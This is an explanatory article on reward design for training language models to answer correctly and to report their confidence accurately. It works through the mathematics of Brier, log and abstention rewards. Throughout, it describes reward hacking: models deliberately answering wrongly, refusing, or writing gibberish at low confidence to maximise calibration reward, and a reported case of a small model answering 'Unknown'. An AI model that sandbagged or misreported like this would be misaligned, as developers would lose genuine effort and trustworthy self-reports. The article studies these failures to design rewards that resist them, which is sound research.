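# Rewarding language models for correct answers and accurate self-reports, and how refusing to answer can exploit the reward

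## Answers, self-reports and the ways a model can exploit a reward for both

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. After training a model on a very large body of text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Most of these rewards depend on whether an answer is correct. Researchers have also begun to reward models for accurate statements about their own answers, such as how likely an answer is to be right. Under some combinations of these two rewards, a model gets a higher reward by refusing a question, or by getting it wrong on purpose, than by trying to answer it.

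### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with a fairly pure form of this procedure. Training starts from a question with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics problem. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A simple program compares each attempt's final answer with the known one or, for programming tasks, runs the code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better-scoring attempts more probable and the others less so. DeepSeek's team ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

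The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending only on how an attempt compares with the others on the same prompt. One consequence, which *RePO* (2025) lists among GRPO's drawbacks, is that every advantage is zero when all attempts in a group earn the same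 reward. The model therefore learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of a second neural network, because a model in training can find shortcuts that score well with such a network without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. The exploits that involve self-reports can arise even when the grader grades every answer correctly, because of the way the scores add up.

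### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

The simplest reward, a correctness-only reward, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It is still used, for example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Under this reward, a model also gets 0 for abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know".

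In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

A model with no information about a person's birthday still has about one chance in 365 of guessing it correctly. A wrong date gets a reward of 0, the same as "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the model's reward, and it raises the expected reward to about 0.0027. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses collects about three points and gives about 997 false dates.

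The same thing happens with GRPO. If three of the twelve unsuccessful attempts in the earlier group were honest admissions of ignorance, each would have the same advantage of −0.58 as the nine wrong answers, so training would discourage "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and gives 0 to every abstention, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are right. The proof is trivial, as they say, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. The result matters because such graders are common. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argued against accuracy-based evaluation again in *Evaluating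 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

Their theorem describes the best policy for a test-taker. It does not show that a particular training run will find that policy, or how quickly. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of the training reward itself, and cites earlier studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

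More capable models would not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, notes that some real-world questions have no answer that a model could find, regardless of its size or search ability. Abstaining is the right response to those questions, but a reward based only on correctness gives no credit for it. Deducting points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do, makes abstaining score higher than answering incorrectly.

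### Questions about the answer

Another approach is to let the model answer a question and then ask it about its answer. The direct question is the original task question, whose answer a grader can mark as correct or incorrect. A meta-question is a question about the model's answer, such as "how likely is it to be correct?" or "did you follow the instructions?", and the model's reply is a self-report. Researchers have trained models to give three kinds of self-report, which differ mainly in what a grader can check them against.

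The simplest self-report is a confidence number. Damani and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and then a number between 0 and 1. The grader has already marked the answer right or wrong, so it can compare the number with that result without further checking. A single result is weak evidence of whether a confidence of 0.7 is accurate, since 0.7 is compatible with both a right and a wrong answer. Only many answers can show whether about 70% of those given with that confidence are right.

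Self-assessment suits tasks, such as proofs, that have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a mathematical proof and then review and score it: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier model, trained on mathematicians' scores, grades the same proof. The reward for the self-report is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a model that gives itself 1 for a proof the verifier scores at 0.5 receives 0.5. A further check, on whether the faults named in the review exist, scales this reward. Shao and colleagues introduced this training because their model, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to declare it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward is only as reliable as the verifier,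 because a model that misses the same error as the verifier still receives full marks for its self-report.

The remaining kind of self-report is an account of the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report that the model writes after its main answer. The report lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether the answer satisfied each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model could not reliably count, and wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. It then stated in its report that it had not met the word counts.

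There is usually no answer key for a self-report. A judge model scores how complete and accurate the report is, without labels showing whether the main answer broke a rule. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this can work because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. That is a hypothesis, and it is a weaker basis for scoring a self-report than comparison with a known answer.

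The designs also differ in whether the self-report's score is used to train the answer as well. Damani and colleagues train the model on a joint reward, the sum of the scores for the answer and the self-report, and Shao and colleagues use a weighted sum. OpenAI keeps the rewards separate and applies the confession's score only to the confession. Under a joint reward, a model can raise its total by changing its answer to suit its self-report.

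### Calibration in ten questions

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Kalai and colleagues use the old comparison with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Researchers repeatedly use two measures of calibration, and an example with ten questions can show how both work.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on five of them and gets four of those right. It states a confidence of 0.4 on the other five and gets one right.

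The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. In the confident group the model stated 0.9 and achieved 0.8, a gap of 0.1. In the unsure group it stated 0.4 and achieved 0.2, a gap of 0.2. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15. A perfect score is 0. (Damani and colleagues divide the range of confidence into ten groups.)

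The Brier score measures each answer separately. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong answer scores 0.9² = 0.81. The scores for the ten answers add up to 1.85, an average of 0.185, and again lower is better.

Now keep the ten answers fixed and change only the confidence numbers:

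| Stated confidence | Correct answers | ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.4 on five | 5 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.185 |
| 0.8 on five answers, 0.2 on five | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.25 |

A model that answers half its questions correctly can get a perfect ECE by stating a confidence of 0.5 every time, but that doesn't help a reader tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. The Brier score, unlike the ECE, penalizes the model for not distinguishing them. So a low ECE on its own is weak evidence that a model can tell which of its answers are correct.

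The Brier score has another property that makes it attractive as a reward. If an answer has a true probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is zero when q equals p. Reporting the probability honestly therefore gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The second term is a penalty that remains even when the report is honest, because the outcome is uncertain. It is largest, at 0.25, when the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and it is 0 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

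### Strategies that need no skill

A badly designed reward can pay for a fixed habit that requires no ability at the task. The literature contains four such habits:

- Always guess. The model gives a definite answer to every question, however little supports it.
- Always abstain. The model replies "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues note that such a model makes no errors, if abstentions do not count as errors.
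- Answer wrongly on purpose and state a confidence of zero.
- Admit to everything. The model reports faults in all its work, real or otherwise. Shao and colleagues found an opening for something similar in their verifier, which could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and inventing the faults to go with it.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model deliberately answers wrongly or abstains, with low confidence, because that earns more reward than an honest attempt. The term covers both behaviors because a grader that only checks for a match with the answer key treats a refusal as an answer with no chance of being correct. If the key has "Paris" and the model writes "I don't know", the grader marks the reply wrong.

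That makes its outcome perfectly predictable, so a model that refuses and states a confidence of 0 always reports its confidence accurately. Ten refusals in the example above would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0, better than any row of the table. An honest attempt at a hard question cannot match this. Even if the model knows that its chance of being correct is exactly one half and states 0.5, it still incurs the unavoidable Brier penalty of 0.25.

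When Damani and colleagues designed their reward, they worried that a model might give answers certain to be wrong to keep its calibration loss small. Tan and colleagues saw this happen under some of the rewards they tested. By the end of training, a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, was answering some questions "Unknown" with confidence 0. Whether this increases a model's total reward depends on how much a correct answer adds compared with how much uncertainty subtracts.

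It also depends on the decision to mark refusals as wrong, which is disputable. When a question cannot be answered from the material supplied, a grader could accept "not enough information" as the correct answer and require the model to state it with full confidence. Or it could require a speculative answer with confidence near zero and a note of what is missing. Tan and colleagues leave this choice to future work. Accepting "not enough information" as correct requires knowing beforehand which questions are unanswerable, and an ordinary answer key does not contain that information.

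## When a joint reward pays for trying: the mathematics

Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. Forecasters can't improve their scores by making the weather more predictable, but a language model can make its own answers predictable by making sure they are wrong. A little algebra shows how large the bonus for correct answers must be before this no longer increases the model's reward.

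### The expected reward of an honest attempt

Let c be the confidence that a model states, between 0 and 1. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer given with that confidence, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Under a correctness-only reward, f(c) is always 1 and g(c) is always 0. If an attempt has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c).

A refusal at confidence 0, which the grader marks wrong, earns g(0).

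Now suppose the Brier score is the whole reward, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Then f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². A calibrated model states c = p and can expect

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p).

This is the negative of the unavoidable Brier penalty. A refusal scores 0, the same as answering when the model is certain of the answer and more than any less certain attempt, so even a model that could answer every question perfectly would gain nothing by answering instead of refusing.

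Adding 1 for a correct answer adds p to the expected reward:

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This is positive whenever the model has any chance of being right, and it increases with that chance. Damani and colleagues train models with this reward and call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

### One hard question under five rewards

The table compares five rewards for a model that has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, knows this, and honestly states 0.3. The last reward uses the log score, another proper scoring rule. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is ln(c) if the answer was correct and ln(1 − c) if it was wrong.

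| Reward | If correct | If wrong | Expected reward for trying | Refusing at confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.31 | 0 |

The model's ability and honesty are the same in every row, but trying earns more than refusing in only two. One is the correctness-only reward, which gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately, since it would earn the same 0.30 by claiming to be 99% sure. The other, correctness plus Brier, is the only one of the five rewards that makes both trying and honest reporting worthwhile.

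In the row for the log score, even a correct answer earns less than a refusal, because the model gets 1 point for being right but loses 1.20 for having said it was probably wrong.

Only the relative sizes of the reward's two parts matter. Halving the fourth reward gives half a point for correctness plus one Brier score, and refusing is just as attractive as before.

### The RLCR theorem

Damani and colleagues prove two properties of correctness plus Brier. For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that the answer is correct. Among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

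They prove this for a wider family of rewards. The model receives a bonus λ for a correct answer, minus a proper scoring rule S, where lower values of S are better. S(c, 1) is the penalty for stating confidence c when the answer is correct, and S(c, 0) is the penalty when it is wrong. The bonus depends only on the answer, so it can't change which confidence is best for that answer. Under a proper scoring rule, that is the model's honest confidence.

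The other half of the proof needs a condition. An honest report earns more as p rises only if the bonus is large enough to cover the extra penalty that a correct answer can carry:

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ, for every p between 0 and 1.

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every p.

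That is why Damani and colleagues state their result for bounded scoring rules, whose penalties cannot grow without limit. For any bounded rule, some bonus is large enough, but a bonus of 1 may be too small. Twice the Brier score is bounded, for example, but its left side reaches 2, so it needs a bonus of 2. Correctness plus twice Brier therefore fails in the table, although it uses the same scoring rule as the reward that works.

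The idea of combining a score for confidence with a bonus for being right goes back to student testing. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) looked for scoring systems under which students maximize their expected score if and only if they honestly report how probable each answer seems to them. They first considered tests that list the possible answers, then found that the scoring system needed what they called a minor modification for tests where students supply their own.

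According to Tan and colleagues, that modification is a constant extra reward when the correct answer is among those the student offers. A student who assigns probabilities to four printed options can't change which one is correct, but one who writes the answer can write nonsense and accurately say that it is wrong. Language models can usually do the same, because they write their own answers.

### Comparing right and wrong at the same confidence

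Tan and colleagues ask which pairs of functions f and g leave a model with no reason to fail on purpose. They call such a pair "non-hackable" and define it by three properties:

- *Interpretability.* The reward for a correct answer rises with stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls with it.
- *Proper scoring.* Whatever the chance of being correct, stating that chance gives the highest expected reward.
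- *Best effort.* The expected reward of an honest report rises with the chance of being correct.

The definition has a strict version and a weak version that allows ties. The correctness-only reward satisfies only the weak version, because misreporting confidence doesn't change the model's reward. Correctness plus Brier satisfies the strict version.

Interpretability follows from proper scoring, so a designer does not have to check it separately. Interpretability is still useful when a model must choose from a fixed list of confidence values, such as whole percentages. Tan and colleagues prove that the best choice is then the listed value just above or just below the true probability.

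Best effort is the property that correctness plus twice Brier lacks, and there is a simple way to test for it. The expected reward of an honest report is p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p). Its slope with respect to p is

f(p) − g(p) + [p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p)],

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. The part in brackets is the effect of a small change in stated confidence while the chance of being correct stays fixed. Under a proper scoring rule the honest report is already the best one, so the expected reward is flat at that point and the bracket is zero. What remains is

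f(p) − g(p).

If a model becomes slightly more likely to be right, a few of its answers change from wrong to right, and each of those earns f instead of g. The model's expected reward rises as long as f is larger than g. So a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

Because f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence. A designer can therefore check a proper reward by looking at what happens as stated confidence approaches 0:

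| Reward | Correct answer at confidence near 0 | Wrong answer at confidence near 0 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Brier score alone | −1 | 0 | no |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | −1 | 0 | no |
| Correctness plus log score | falls without limit | 0 | no |

Correctness plus the Brier score only just ensures that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one. With any greater weight on the Brier score, a correct answer given with very low confidence would earn less.

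The joint reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions, because the slope of p² is 2p, which is close to zero when p is small. A model that raises its chance of answering a question correctly from 1% to 2% gains 0.0003 in expected reward, compared with 0.01 under the correctness-only reward. Halving the weight of the Brier score would raise that gain to about 0.005 but weaken the incentive to report confidence accurately.

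Tan and colleagues present their result as a generalization of the RLCR theorem, since f and g can have many shapes and the extra reward for being correct can vary with confidence. But the underlying inequality is the same, because substituting f(c) = λ − S(c, 1) and g(c) = −S(c, 0) turns Damani and colleagues' condition into f(c) ≥ g(c).

What Tan and colleagues add is a recipe for building every reward that satisfies it. Choose a function v(c) that is never negative, and let the two rewards change with confidence at the rates

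f′(c) = (1 − c) · v(c) and g′(c) = −c · v(c).

The starting values must then make f at least as large as g at the lowest confidence. (Tan and colleagues write the same condition with h(c) = −v(c).) If a model's true chance of being correct is c, stating a slightly higher confidence gains reward at a rate of (1 − c) · v(c) when the answer is right, which happens with probability c, and loses it at a rate of c · v(c) when the answer is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − c. The expected gain and loss cancel, so moving away from the honest number does not increase the expected reward. A constant v of 2, with both rewards starting at 0, produces correctness plus Brier. The same family can also be described by thresholds below which a test-taker should abstain.

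The recipe can also produce a safe reward that is unbounded. With v(c) = 1/(1 − c), a correct answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this reward the Brier-log hybrid. The loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, as it does under the log score. But both rewards are 0 at confidence 0, and the correct answer earns more at every higher confidence. The log score is unsafe because its penalty for a correct answer also grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

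### Why a model would refuse some questions and answer others

When a reward fails the test, it need not favour refusal everywhere. Under correctness plus twice Brier, the expected reward of an honest attempt is

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p,

which is negative below p = 0.5 and positive above it. One half is the break-even accuracy: a model that maximizes its reward answers the questions it is more likely than not to get right, and refuses the rest. For correctness plus the log score there is no such neat solution, but Tan and colleagues calculate the break-even accuracy as about 0.648. A question that the model can answer correctly 60% of the time is therefore worth attempting under twice Brier (an expected 0.12) and worth refusing under the log score (−0.07).

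More generally, if the bonus is 1 and the Brier score is multiplied by k, where k is at least 1, the break-even accuracy is 1 − 1/k. It is 0 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and two thirds for k = 3.

Suppose that half the questions in a training set are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Under twice Brier, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.72 on an easy question and −0.12 on a hard one. A model that tries every question averages 0.30 and answers 60% of them correctly. If it refuses the hard questions, its average reward rises to 0.36, but it answers 45% of all questions correctly. Training on this reward therefore favours the model that gives fewer correct answers.

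Tan and colleagues point out that this exploitation could be hard to notice. Overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones. Splitting the results by difficulty would reveal the problem, and in one of their training sets accuracy did fall most sharply on the hardest questions.

Tan and colleagues describe a way for a model to increase its reward without refusing outright. It replaces some of its answers with gibberish and lowers its stated confidence to match. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. Under twice Brier, an honest attempt gives an average reward of −0.12. If the model writes gibberish half the time, its chance of being correct falls to 10%, and stating 0.1 raises the average reward to −0.08 while keeping the model perfectly calibrated. If it writes gibberish every time and states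 0, the reward rises to 0.

The shape of 2p² − p also suggests that the route to refusal may differ between questions. The curve is lowest at p = 0.25 (for the log score, the lowest point is about 0.27). Below that point, a small drop in accuracy raises the reward, so a model could drift towards refusal in small steps. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a small improvement in accuracy raises the reward, even though refusing would raise it more. A model in that range would presumably have to produce some refusals by chance before training could reinforce them. This is an inference from the formula, and the actual path also depends on the training algorithm and on what the model tends to write at the start.

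### Making the log score safe

One advantage of the log score is that it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence loses at most 1 point under the Brier score but 6.9 under the log score. A developer who wants to keep that severity can combine two changes.

One option is to clip the confidence so that it can't be too close to 0 or 1. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model writes a whole number n from 0 to 100, and the program converts it to (n + 0.5)/101. The lowest confidence is then 1/202, or about 0.5%, and the highest is 201/202. Tan and colleagues trace the idea to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Shuford and colleagues described.

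Clipping makes the penalty finite, but it remains large. With a full-weight log score, a correct answer at a confidence of 1/202 receives a reward of 1 − ln(202), or about −4.3, while a wrong answer at the same confidence receives about −0.005. A model with very little chance of success would therefore still get a higher reward by making sure it fails.

The other change is to reduce the weight of the log score, which Tan and colleagues set to 1/ln(202), or about 0.19. At this weight, a correct answer given with the lowest confidence earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns about −0.001, so the reward passes the test at every confidence the model can state. In the earlier example, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of about 0.18 instead of −0.31.

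If the weight were lowered without clipping, a model that could state a confidence of exactly 0 would still gain by refusing questions it had less than about a 1.3% chance of answering correctly. This would do little harm in most training sets, and Tan and colleagues consider exploitation unlikely in practice once the weight is small enough, for example below 0.1. The general formula supports their view, because the test fails only when confidence is below 1/(1 + e^(1/k)), where k is the weight. This threshold is 0.27 at full weight, 0.12 at half weight and less than 0.00005 at a weight of 0.1.

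A lower weight also reduces the penalty for confident errors. With the reduced weight and the clipping, the largest possible penalty is 1, the same as under the Brier score, so the repair removes much of the severity that made the log score attractive. If severity is the aim, the Brier-log hybrid is the more natural choice because it keeps an unlimited penalty for confident errors without needing any repair.

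### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Honesty is optimal under every strictly non-hackable reward, but these rewards differ in how much a model loses when its stated confidence is slightly wrong. This loss, which Tan and colleagues call the miscalibration penalty, is the expected reward for an honest report minus the expected reward for the confidence the model states.

For correctness plus Brier, the penalty is (p − c)², so overstating confidence by 0.2 is penalized as much as understating it by 0.2. Other choices of v penalize one error more than the other. If v is larger at low confidence, understating is penalized more, so a model unsure of its own chances does better to err upwards. Overstating is penalized more when v is larger at high confidence.

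Tan and colleagues arrange these rewards on a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident: correctness-only, the Overconfidence-k family, correctness plus Brier in the middle, the Underconfidence-k family, and the Brier-log hybrid. A larger k puts a reward further from the middle. The table gives the penalties for a model whose true chance of being correct is 0.5, and the expected reward for an honest attempt at the earlier 30% question. Correctness-only gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one at every confidence. The other rewards approach 1 for a fully confident correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer with no confidence.

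| Reward | Penalty for stating 0.7 | Penalty for stating 0.3 | Honest attempt at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.13 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.09 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.07 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.05 |

Although Correctness-only has no penalty in either direction, it belongs at the overconfident end of the spectrum because the Overconfidence-k rewards approach it as k grows. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with rewards from that end tended to be more overconfident.

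Tan and colleagues suggest using a reward that leans towards overconfidence or underconfidence when a model has limited capacity or training is difficult, and some calibration must be traded for accuracy. Moving towards the underconfident end reduces the reward for honest attempts at hard questions, from 0.13 under Overconfidence-4 to 0.05 under the hybrid (last column of the table). This weaker incentive might be justified in an application where confident errors are dangerous, but it is a drawback if the main aim is to teach a model to solve problems it usually fails.

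### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume the grader is always right. In practice, a model learns to predict the grader's verdict. If a grader rejects one in ten correct answers because they are in an unexpected format, a model that is always right gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.9. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can bias a model's confidence. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training set to problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error.

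The probability p in these formulas refers to the model's uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. Once the answer is written, its objective chance of being correct is either 0 or 1, but Damani and colleagues note that a model with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about which it is.

The results cover a single answer marked either right or wrong. They do not directly cover a proof that earns partial credit, or a response that lists several possible answers with a probability for each. Tan and colleagues leave both to future work.

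The comparison also leaves out any other rewards or penalties. A bonus for correct formatting makes no difference if refusals can receive it too, but a penalty for long reasoning could matter, because trying has only a small advantage on hard questions. Suppose a developer deducts 0.01 for the extra text that an attempt requires. Under correctness plus Brier, refusing is then better whenever p² is below 0.01, which is when the model has less than a 10% chance of being correct. Under a correctness-only reward, the same deduction would make refusing better only when that chance is below 1%.

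Finally, the theorems describe the policy with the highest expected reward, which training may not reach. This matters most early in training, when a model is likely to be overconfident. Under correctness plus Brier, a model that states confidence c when its true chance of being correct is p has an expected reward of 2pc − c². If it states 0.8 on the 30% question, it gets −0.16 on average, less than the 0 for refusing. An attempt has a lower expected reward than a refusal whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance of being correct.

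Such a model can improve its reward by refusing, but it can improve it more by continuing to try and lowering its stated confidence to 0.3, which earns 0.09. The theorem guarantees that the honest attempt earns more than refusing, but training might still lead the model to refuse first. Conversely, a model may never learn to exploit an unsafe reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on factual questions with correctness plus the log score as the reward, it kept answering them.

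## Pricing "I don't know" as a third outcome: the mathematics

The rewards in the previous section treat a refusal as a wrong answer. A three-way reward gives "I don't know" its own value, usually between the values of a wrong answer and a correct one. The model has to decide whether answering is worth the risk of being wrong, but it doesn't have to state a confidence.

### The break-even accuracy

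Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. An attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

This equals the 0 for abstaining when

p = λ/(1 + λ).

That is the break-even accuracy, above which the model should answer and below which it should abstain.

| Penalty λ | Break-even accuracy | Expected reward for trying at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.8 |
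|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The popular choice of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer therefore sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half, however hard the questions are, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*.

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, λ/(1 + λ) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This changes no decisions, and the credit for abstaining now equals the break-even accuracy. With λ = 3, the rewards become 1, 0.75 and 0.

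A penalty for wrong answers and a credit for abstaining both raise the accuracy a model needs before answering is worthwhile. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and an abstention scores s, the break-even accuracy is (s + λ)/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, adding a credit of 0.5 raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the earlier rule written in terms of the threshold. If λ = t/(1 − t), then 1 + λ = 1/(1 − t), so λ/(1 + λ) = t.

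(For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Stating the threshold matters because otherwise the ranking of models depends on a penalty missing from their instructions. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 50 and gets 45 right. With no penalty, they score 60 and 45. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, they score 20 and 40. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can answer more questions when the penalty is low and fewer when it is high, so it may be the best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues add that grading will then be objective even if the exact thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, or even random.

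### When refusing everything is optimal

Kalai and colleagues designed this rule for evaluations, but other researchers have used it as a training reward. A threshold that suits a finished model may be too high for a model that has not yet learned the task.

Suppose a model early in training has between a 10% and a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, every answer has a negative expected reward, and the best policy is to refuse everything. Once all 16 responses to a question are refusals, they earn the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO. The model then stops practising, even though practice might have raised its accuracy to 80%. Raising the credit for abstaining can cause the same problem, even if the penalty stays the same.

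Refusing everything can also be tempting when some questions are easy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, built a training set in which 80% of the questions were hard for the model, with an accuracy of 15% to 35%, and 20% were easy, with an accuracy of at least 90%. They used a penalty of 4.5, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 0.82. Taking 25% and 95% as typical accuracies gives these average rewards per question:

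| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.15 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer everything | −2.36 |

The selective policy is best, but only by a small margin. A model that starts out answering every question can get most of the available improvement by switching to refusing every question, without learning to tell easy questions from hard ones.

### From many thresholds to a confidence report

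A model can state its confidence instead of deciding whether to abstain. The grader picks a threshold, counts the answer if the stated confidence is above it, and otherwise treats the response as an abstention. It can do this for several thresholds and add up the results.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9. A model that states 0.8 answers at the first two thresholds and abstains at 0.9, so it earns 2 points if it is correct and loses 4 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being correct is also 0.8, it answers only at the thresholds where it can expect to gain points, and its expected total is 0.8. Claiming 0.95 would make it also answer at 0.9, where it can expect to lose points, and lower the expected total to −0.2. Claiming 0.6 would make it abstain at 0.75, where it could expect to gain points, and lower the expected total to 0.6.

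Jiayun Wu, Sean Wu and their respective colleagues had already built training rewards and evaluation scores along these lines. Tan and colleagues treat the general case, in which the thresholds cover the whole range from 0 to 1 and each has a weight w(t). Only thresholds below the stated confidence c contribute, so the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

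Tan and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to their recipe for non-hackable rewards, with w(t) = (1 − t) · v(t), apart from the constants that set the starting values of f and g.

Two choices of weight give rewards from the previous section. With w(t) = 2(1 − t),

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This is exactly correctness plus Brier. If all thresholds have equal weight, w(t) = 1, then

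f(c) = c

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c),

which is the Brier-log hybrid. The two rewards differ in how much strict thresholds count. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. The weight 2(1 − t) shrinks fast enough to cancel that growth, but equal weights do not, so the hybrid has no upper limit on the cost of a confident error.

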